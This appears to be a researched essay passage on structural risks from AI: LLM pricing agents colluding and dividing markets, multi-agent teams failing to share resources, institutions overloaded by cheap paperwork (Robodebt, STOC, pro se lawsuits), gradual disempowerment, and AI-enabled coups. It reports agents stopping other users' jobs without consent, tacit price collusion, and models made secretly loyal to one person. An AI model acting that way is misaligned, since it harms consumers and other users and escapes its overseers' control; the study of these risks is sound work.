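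In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. In each round, each copy received past prices, past profits and its own earlier notes, then chose a new price. The researchers told the copies to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The copies quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

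Small changes in the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices. One version told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while another reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were higher under the first. A shop owner might write either version without thinking about competition law. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to concern about price wars in the agents' written plans.

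Sellers can avoid competing by dividing up a market as well as by keeping prices high. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a simulated market with several products, in which LLM agents act as sellers and choose how much of each product to supply instead of what to charge. The agents divided the market between them, as a cartel might assign each member its own territory.

Both experiments used models much weaker than today's. A stronger model might sustain high prices more reliably, or might undercut a predictable rival for profit. Because the results are sensitive to wording, it is also risky to predict from them what would happen in real shops, as it was when Pham and colleagues had models play the race game. Sellers can already try this kind of pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a system that uses a language model to price products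 in online shops, and a blueprint from Anthropic for building shopping and merchant agents.

### Why competition law struggles

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so courts look for an agreement. Two petrol station managers who promise not to undercut each other break the law, but a manager who only matches the price posted across the road does not, even if both stations end up charging the cartel price. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations also only observed prices and responded to them.

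A ban on high prices would require courts to work out what the competitive price would have been, and sellers could not know in advance whether their own prices were legal. Requiring an agreement protects ordinary competition, in which sellers respond to each other all the time. But it also means that the law constrains AI companies that openly agree to slow down more than programs that keep prices high without one.

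The case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, fit the law more easily because the landlords shared data. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the federal complaint alleged agreements to share competitively sensitive information and use it to align rents. The Justice Department also alleged that the software limited rent decreases and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers exchanged sensitive information. Two separately owned learning programs would not produce contracts or meetings that could serve as evidence.

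In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases or aligned rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The terms would last seven years, or as few as four if the department saw no further need for them, according to Reed Smith.

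Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called the deal a sham. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing," he said, according to Common Dreams. His objection has some merit, since competing landlords could keep using the same software with public rent data, and the programs in the simulations never needed private data. But the settlement would also remove features that had kept rents from falling.

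Pricing software could also lower some rents, for instance by detecting weak demand sooner than a manager would. A ban would then cost those renters money.

Renters began filing their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in October 2026. The settlements cover people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use the software, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and this major test of pricing software ended without a ruling on whether it had broken the law.

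Other cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents covered by the private settlements. A judge has cancelled the District's March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

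### New state laws

State legislators have tried to restrict algorithmic price fixing. Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* counted seven such bills in 2024 and 33 by July 2025, most of them about rents. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes several that became law.

| State | What the law prohibits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Using a shared pricing algorithm that draws on competitors' data as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices | In force since January 2026, for all industries |
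| Connecticut | Using software that processes competitors' private data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function" | A federal court temporarily blocked this provision in September 2026 |
| New Jersey | Certain ways of coordinating rents, including through algorithms and sensitive data | Takes effect in July 2027 |

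RealPage challenged the New York law as a restriction on free speech. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that Judge Valerie Caproni treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech. New York therefore had to show a reasonable fit between the law and its goals. Caproni thought the state would probably fail to do so, though she called the decision a "close call". The state asked her to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage urged her not to. Her reasoning might not protect a program that sets prices itself, because such a program makes no recommendations.

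Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, object that vague rules that differ from state to state leave software companies and their customers unsure what is legal. California's law supports their complaint, because it prohibits coercion without defining it. According to Davis Polk, courts applying the older laws disagree about whether to weigh a pricing algorithm's effects case by case, and evidence that the algorithm used competitors' information has been important to the outcomes.

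The new laws also do not cover the situation in the simulations. California still requires a conspiracy or coercion, and Connecticut's ban applies only when private data about competitors is used. Two petrol stations whose separately bought programs learned from each other's posted prices would probably break neither law. Legislators have mainly dealt with shared software and data, which are easier to prove and, so far, better documented.

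### One agent for each person

Personal AI agents can also produce poor results for a group, even when its members are not competing for customers. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone, which they call a coordinator. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings:

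- Researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers' agents had to get corrected code into a shared product before a release, with too little testing capacity for all of it.
- Patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's routine appointment.
- Personal assistants arranged a group meal, reservation or trip in which one user had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

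The coordinator did better in every setting. The table compares it with teams whose agents could message one another. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team |
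|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured the user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not exchange messages almost completely failed at the computing task, reaching 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

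Agents were less active in larger teams sharing the computing budget. As team size rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a related failure, in which agents leave shared capacity idle despite evidence that it has grown.

Other agents were too active. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher for the group, but that would not help a researcher whose job had been stopped.

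These results are weaker evidence of a structural problem than the petrol station results. An agent that never acts serves its owner badly, so the group's loss did not come only from agents doing their jobs. The coordinator also had the advantages of seeing every request and being able to act on all of them. At the clinic, with GPT-5.6-sol, the coordinator led the team by 36 percentage points when patients gave their information over several calls, but by only 4 points when each patient gave it all in one call. For that model, most of the gap came from scattered information rather than conflicting interests. With Opus 5, the gap stayed above 12 points either way, often because agents had the facts but still offered a later day.

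Better rules closed much of the gap. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to accept substitutes for a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's. Part of that gain probably came from telling the agents more clearly what counted as success.

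In the group bookings, agents often placed the order before reading a message about the user's request. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, and the agent then honoured the request in 73 per cent of them. It also did so in 46 per cent of reruns without the check, so much of the recovery was due to chance.

These remedies work only if someone can impose them on every agent. A clinic can impose them on its own booking system, but agents that meet on the open internet may have no common owner or platform. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team lead, which helped with the computing budget, will not always be available in systems that arise on their own.

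A single coordinator would not always be an improvement either, because it may not account for everyone it affects. At the clinic, the arrangement affected only patients, and all their appointments counted in the score. Landlords who use the same program to set rents also have something like a coordinator, but the better it serves them as a group, the more their tenants may pay.

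## Public institutions when paperwork becomes cheap

Courts, scientific conferences and benefits offices have limited capacity, like the fully booked clinic in the experiment with AI agents. They have rarely had to ration it openly, because the effort of producing documents limited how many there were. A lawsuit took weeks to draft, a research paper took months, and an official had to spend time on a person's file before accusing them of owing money. When software removes most of that effort, the number of documents rises but the institution's capacity to check them stays the same.

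Suppose an office can examine 100 documents a week and receives 90. If that doubles to 180, the office must either leave 80 unread or spend just over half as long on each. The problem is structural because every sender may have a good reason to write, and one sender holding back would not noticeably shorten the queue.

Effort also carried information, since few people took that much trouble over a hopeless case. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026) summarises a model of hiring by four researchers at Stanford and Cornell. In the model, employers read written applications to decide which applicants are worth the cost of a proper assessment. As AI makes applications easier to write and less revealing, employers give them less weight and rely more on work experience. This does the most harm to people who would have suited the job but have no experience. The model is purely theoretical and does not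 estimate how many people this affects.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the institution itself used simple automation, not advanced AI, to send out documents with little effort. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with income figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax figures usually covered a whole year. The department used a method called income averaging, in which it divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

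An example with simplified rates shows how this created false debts. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, and recipients lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $150. A woman has no work for the first half of the year, claims the benefit and correctly reports earning nothing. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

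| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $600 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $175 | None claimed |

On these figures, she appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight and been overpaid $425 each time. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of $5,525, although she owes nothing.

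Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the method for the official inquiry, explains in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it was especially unsuitable for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide. He noticed the flaw in 2017 but thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* (ANU Reporter).

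Before the scheme, an officer normally investigated a mismatch, often by asking the employer for pay records. Officers handled about 20,000 of these reviews a year. Once the system could start reviews without an officer checking each one, the number rose to about 20,000 a week at its peak. The department also reversed the burden of proof, which moved the work of checking from officials to recipients. Recipients now had to show that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010. If they could not, or did not reply, the department could use the average to calculate a debt.

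Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet left out their warning. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view in a draft opinion, and the department that had commissioned it never asked for a final version. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme was already facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016.

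Tribunals that hear welfare appeals also ruled against averaging many times, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes. The government did not appeal these rulings to a higher level. First-level decisions were not public and bound the department only in the case at hand, so a successful appeal spared one person a debt while the department kept sending letters to everyone else. A tribunal that corrects mistakes one case at a time can cope with careless officers, but not with the same mistake in hundreds of thousands of files. The scheme ended only after the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

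By then, the department had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that Holmes also criticised the offices of the ombudsman and the information commissioner, which are meant to hold departments to account.

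Robodebt was a less structural problem than large numbers of documents arriving from many senders, because one minister or senior official could have stopped it. Doing so would have meant giving up savings the government had already counted in its budget. Automation removed the manual review that had limited earlier mistakes. An officer who must open every file can make only so many errors in a week, and may refuse to send a letter that looks wrong. Such refusals are one way officials restrain their superiors.

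### Research papers that their authors may not understand

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is receiving many more submissions. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC received about 800 papers for its 2025 and 2026 conferences, apparently for each one. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. In November 2026, STOC listed 1,665 submissions.

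The committee described its rules as experiments. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names and make their papers public, which lets reviewers use AI models without exposing confidential work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose how, but reviewers also need the authors' consent.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, so the committee may have had fewer than 1,665 papers to review.

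It is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share had been only 4 per cent in April 2026. Only 6 per cent of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. If a quarter of the STOC submissions had used AI and would not have existed without it, AI would account for about 416 papers, roughly half the increase. This estimate is crude because some authors do not admit to using AI, the models improved between August and November, and theoretical computer scientists may use them more than mathematicians do.

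Submissions also rose by 50 and 66 per cent at two other theory conferences, according to STOC's committee. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, they rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. Machine learning was already growing quickly, but there is no equally obvious reason for submissions in theoretical computer science to double in a year. AI is probably the main cause of STOC's increase, although some of the extra papers may be good work by experts who now finish sooner.

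Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, traces part of the problem to before AI. Departments were already counting publications, and young researchers responded by splitting their work into the smallest papers a conference would accept. Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." On this account, AI made it much easier to produce the long publication lists that the profession already rewarded.

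*AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that between a quarter and a half of economics working papers contained AI writing by the summer of 2026. Yet submissions to economics conferences and journals had grown much less than submissions to ICLR. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that economists lack the sudden supply of new questions that AI researchers have, and that their custom of defending work before critical audiences may discourage people from submitting papers they barely understand. Many economics journals also charge submission fees, which may also limit submissions.

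Some direct evidence supports the worry about understanding. An editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invited authors to discuss ten submissions, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers. The editor had picked papers already heading for rejection, so the result cannot be generalized to typical authors.

The overload can also harm authors who did nothing unusual. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that rejected a paper unread because its "reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace".

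### Lawsuits without lawyers

A court cannot turn a case away because it is too busy. The researchers Anand Shah and Joshua Levy examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases from 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. People who sued without a lawyer, known as pro se litigants, filed about 23,000 lawsuits a year until 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They filed 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Their share of civil cases rose from 11 to 16.8 per cent.

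Each case also involved more work. Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI* quotes researchers as finding that court record entries from the first 180 days of pro se cases rose by 158 per cent. The number of cases rose by about 80 per cent, so each case seems to have produced roughly 40 per cent more entries, and the cases did not finish any faster.

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI writing. The share it flagged rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to more than 18 per cent in 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors are unreliable and that AI does not explain all the growth. This objection has some support, because the lawsuits above the old yearly average made up about 45 per cent of the 2025 total, far more than the share with detectable AI text. AI could still account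 for the difference if people used it for advice and wrote the complaints themselves, or if the detector missed a lot of AI text, but other causes are possible.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million filings and found a similar rise in the share of pro se cases, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent. The rise remained after adjusting for earlier trends, which makes coincidence less likely, but the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it.

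AI helps some people who sue without a lawyer. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a father and son named Zhong who used AI to draft lawsuits over the treatment of Asian American applicants. The father, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, called AI "a game changer". The Zhongs have had some early success, but the increase in filings has not generally led to more victories. Law & Inequality's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, written by someone who worked at a law firm for defendants, describes filings that looked increasingly professional but remained legally unsound.

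A defendant must answer a weak complaint much as it would a strong one, usually through a lawyer who charges by the hour. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports one firm's finding that pro se employment lawsuits rose by 49 per cent in 2025. Some of those employers will have broken the law and would previously have escaped a lawsuit because the worker could not afford a lawyer. Counting every new case as a burden ignores these valid claims, an objection also made in Georgetown Law's response.

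Language models sometimes invent court decisions. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting several. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin passed 1,000 such cases worldwide in 2026, many involving people without lawyers. Judges have imposed fines, dismissed claims and, in some courts, required people to disclose AI use or certify that they checked their citations. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew their own rulings, which contained errors, after their staff had used AI to help draft them.

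### Public comments

American agencies must usually invite public comments before they make a rule, and must respond to significant points. Fake comments were a problem even before advanced AI. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. In 2019, a student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho. These were more than half of the comments submitted, and people could not reliably distinguish them from human ones.

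In 2025, southern California's regional air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. The Los Angeles Times reported that many came through a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. The agency's board narrowly rejected the plan, but nobody has shown how many comments were false or whether the comments decided the vote.

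In principle, the number of comments should matter little, because a comment period is not a vote. In 2021, an official body that advises federal agencies recommended that they use software to group identical comments and let people disown comments sent in their names. Grouping works well for form letters, but less well for thousands of letters that AI has worded differently, because any of them might contain a new point that the agency must answer.

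### Does AI erode the institutions themselves?

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that AI does more fundamental damage to institutions than overloading them. In its account, courts, universities and the press work because people in defined roles learn from one another, disagree openly and answer for their decisions. This lets an institution change without losing its legitimacy.

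Law professors Hartzog and Silbey think AI weakens this process in three ways. People who hand their work to AI stop building and using expertise. Automated decisions skip the points where someone could object or take responsibility. And people who deal with machines instead of colleagues or officials lose the human ties that make cooperation possible. According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they believe this mostly happens when AI works as intended. They warn that without rules, "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution".

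Robodebt supports their argument about decisions, since the system raised debts that no officer had considered. It supports their argument about expertise less well. The lawyers and tribunal members had the necessary knowledge and used it, but the people running the scheme did not have to listen, so more expertise would have achieved little without more authority. Similarly, the employees who checked the 737 MAX under delegated oversight could spot a problem but could not stop the aircraft.

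STOC's committee shares the concern about human ties. It wants the conference to remain a place where researchers meet and question one another, and it fears talks by authors who cannot answer questions about their papers. Hartzog and Silbey's argument is harder to apply to the courts, because many pro se litigants never had a lawyer for AI to replace, and their realistic alternative to a chatbot was often to give up.

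AI may also help institutions cope. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private comments on a draft before they submit it. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94 per cent of participants in a STOC trial found the tool helpful. At another conference, 35.4 per cent of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Both figures reflect authors' opinions, which ICLR's organisers and Google reported jointly. Reviewers may find fewer errors in each paper, but they still have just as many papers to read.

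The prediction that institutions will dissolve looks too strong on the evidence so far. Institutions are changing their rules within months, which shows the adaptability that Hartzog and Silbey value. How well they adapt depends largely on who bears the burden.

### Who pays for the remedies

Limiting how much each person can submit is the easiest remedy to administer, but it can hurt newcomers most. ICLR lets an established author submit 20 papers, but someone who has never published at a major conference in the field can submit only one. A beginner must therefore choose between two good ideas, even though a senior researcher can submit 15 mediocre ones. STOC sets the same limit for every author, but it doesn't cap the total, and submissions still doubled. Courts can restrict people who repeatedly file baseless lawsuits, but capping everyone else's filings would deny some people justice.

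Naming authors puts their reputations at risk, but it disadvantages lesser-known researchers, since reviewers who know the names may favour famous people and universities. Naming works less well in court, where litigants already give their names. Lawyers who invent citations risk losing their licences, a penalty that doesn't apply to litigants who represent themselves.

A fee makes senders pay for some of the work they cause. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, which did not prevent the surge in filings. A fee high enough to prevent it would deter poor people with good claims before it deterred rich people with bad ones. Courts can waive the fee for poor people, but then it no longer limits their filings. A journal fee that is trivial to a wealthy laboratory may exclude a researcher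 in a poor country.

Requiring proof of understanding targets the problem more precisely. Making a 25-minute video adds little work to a paper that took months, but a lot to one that took an evening with an AI model. It still takes honest authors some hours, and it may disadvantage people who speak English poorly or dislike being filmed. Reviewers would also spend time on any videos they watched, and 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each would last almost 700 hours.

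Employers could use the same approach. Fortnow quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. In the Stanford and Cornell model, a cheap intermediate assessment can give inexperienced applicants another chance if it reveals something their applications do not.

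AI screening could remove the reviewers' burden. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 some authors will have to take an automated interview before their papers can go to full review. The journal also gives every paper one AI-generated review of its soundness, alongside the human reviews. Screening takes the institution little effort, but an author whom the software misjudges must find a person willing to look again. A journal's mistake usually only delays the author, who can submit elsewhere, but someone whom a court or benefits office wrongly screens out has nowhere else to go.

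The remedies for a flood of submissions would not have prevented Robodebt, because the government was sending the letters. The department could have taken on the burden of proof by getting pay records before it claimed a debt. One of the royal commission's 57 recommendations was a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Such a body could examine the method behind all the letters at once, which the tribunals had no power to do.

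## Governments and companies that no longer need people's cooperation

Robodebt could grow so large because the department no longer needed an officer to open each file. Governments depend on the cooperation of many people, including the taxpayers who fund them and the soldiers who defend them, and companies depend on workers and customers. Because these people can withhold their cooperation, they have some influence even where they have no vote.

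*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end much of governments' and companies' dependence on people's cooperation. As AI replaced the human work that institutions depend on, people would slowly lose influence over them. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning a takeover.

### The argument in six premises

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to be paid, and those workers are customers too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so businesses earn most of their money by supplying things people want.

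The second premise is that people influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also by being needed. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs guards. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more than voting, and that people overlook this because they have always been needed.

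The third premise is that AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sums to do. If AI can also do the rest, displaced workers may have no better job to move into. Employers would have strong reasons to switch, since they can copy an AI worker cheaply and pay no social security contributions for it. The expectation that AI will master a skill could by itself speed up the change, because students and companies may stop investing in that skill, leaving fewer skilled people to compete with AI.

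A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies could have less financial reason to grant workers' demands. As a simplified example that ignores elections, suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from workers. A long strike that cuts revenue from workers by a quarter would cost the government $20 billion, so granting a demand that costs $5 billion would be cheaper. If AI companies provided $90 billion and workers only $10 billion, the same strike would cost $2.5 billion, and refusing the demand would be cheaper.

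Fourth, AI may act on bad incentives more effectively than people do. Kulveit and colleagues give culture as an example. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI models that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going. A harmless early case is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

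The fifth premise is that the three systems make one another worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they rely on its goodwill just when it no longer needs their taxes.

The final premise is that, if all this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less influence. For example, if their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 15 per cent, after 20 years they are more than two and a half times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen by 84 per cent.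 In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment has the least support. Kulveit and colleagues say it could plausibly end in human extinction, but there is no historical example of an economy that did not need people. Someone could accept the first five premises and still expect people to end up comfortable but unimportant, which would be a different but still serious loss.

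### Why loyal AI may not prevent this

Much safety research aims to align AI models, meaning to make them do what their users or developers want. Success might not stop gradual disempowerment, because users want different things. Suppose a director asks an aligned model how to cut costs, and it correctly recommends replacing the staff. A minister's model correctly recommends courting the AI companies that now pay most of the taxes. An employee's model gives sound advice on retraining, but for a job that will soon disappear too. The employee ends up worse off even though each model served its user, as the pricing programs served their sellers.

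Loyal models could also help people resist. They could warn their users early and negotiate for them, making it much easier for millions of people to act together. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing such AI delegates. But a delegate has little bargaining power if its user has nothing the other side needs.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems AI brings, but that people must make certain arrangements before it arrives. One example is an agreement to share power, which rivals can accept more easily while none of them knows who will come out ahead.

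### A faster route through a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power quickly. In an interview about the paper (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025), Davidson says that people staging coups have always needed helpers. The paper identifies three ways in which AI could make helpers unnecessary.

The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI workers loyal to them rather than to the law or the institution. Someone who builds AI models could make them secretly loyal to one person while they appear to serve everyone, and that loyalty would spread to any organisation that adopted the models, including the armed forces. A few people could also have exclusive access to models far stronger than anyone else's, which would give them an advantage in planning, hacking and weapons development. Recursive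 self-improvement could quickly widen that advantage.

People who work at AI companies are among those best placed to do this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, names AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He points out that they control large data centres, know the most about how to use the models, and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

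A coup is a clear case of misuse, since it would not happen if the plotters had other motives, but how easily they could carry it out is a structural problem. A state that runs its army and ministries on one company's models gives whoever controls that company the opportunity to stage one, however decent the current managers are.

### How refusal works as a check

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commanders of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, declined to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

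Refusal fails when too few people join in. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the crackdown. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by making their victory look certain. Plotters with an army of obedient machines would not need to persuade soldiers that they were going to win.

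Human refusal is also a safeguard because many different people have to cooperate. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If they are replaced by 20 copies of one AI model that also has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and the copies all reach the same decision, the chance rises to 90 per cent. Real officers watch one another, as Singh's account implies, so their decisions aren't independent and 12 per cent is too low. Still, the example shows that replacing many people with one model can remove a safeguard even if the model is no more obedient than each of them was.

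The same uniformity could make AI a better safeguard than people. If developers train a model to refuse such orders reliably, every copy will refuse, whereas some people might comply to protect their pensions. The safeguard would then depend almost entirely on whoever trains the model and can later change it.

Like officials and soldiers, citizens can refuse to cooperate. They can protest or, as a last resort, revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make this harder, because a state that can predict unrest can stop it before it grows.

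### Do rulers with oil concede less?

Oil-funded states offer a partial test of these claims. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, rather than taxes on its citizens. In theory, such a government has less need to bargain with citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and region. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments taxed lightly and spent freely on patronage, they spent more on internal security, and oil wealth did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that often precede demands for democracy.

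Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing countries with one another can mislead. Weak institutions may keep a country undemocratic and also prevent it from developing industries other than oil. The country is then both dependent on oil and undemocratic, although oil caused neither the weak institutions nor the dictatorship. They used data going back to 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic as its reliance on oil and minerals grew, compared with how it would otherwise have developed. They found no such pattern, and in many versions of the analysis resource wealth seemed to help democracy.

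Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign oil companies had kept much of the profit, and governments gained control of it when they nationalised the industry. They found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely in the later period. This fits the theory, because oil money can free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only if the ruler receives it. But Andersen and Ross proposed the dividing line after seeing Haber and Menaldo's results, and the later period is short. The evidence seems good enough to say that oil has helped some autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. It doesn't seem good enough to say that oil turns established democracies into autocracies, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, remains one.

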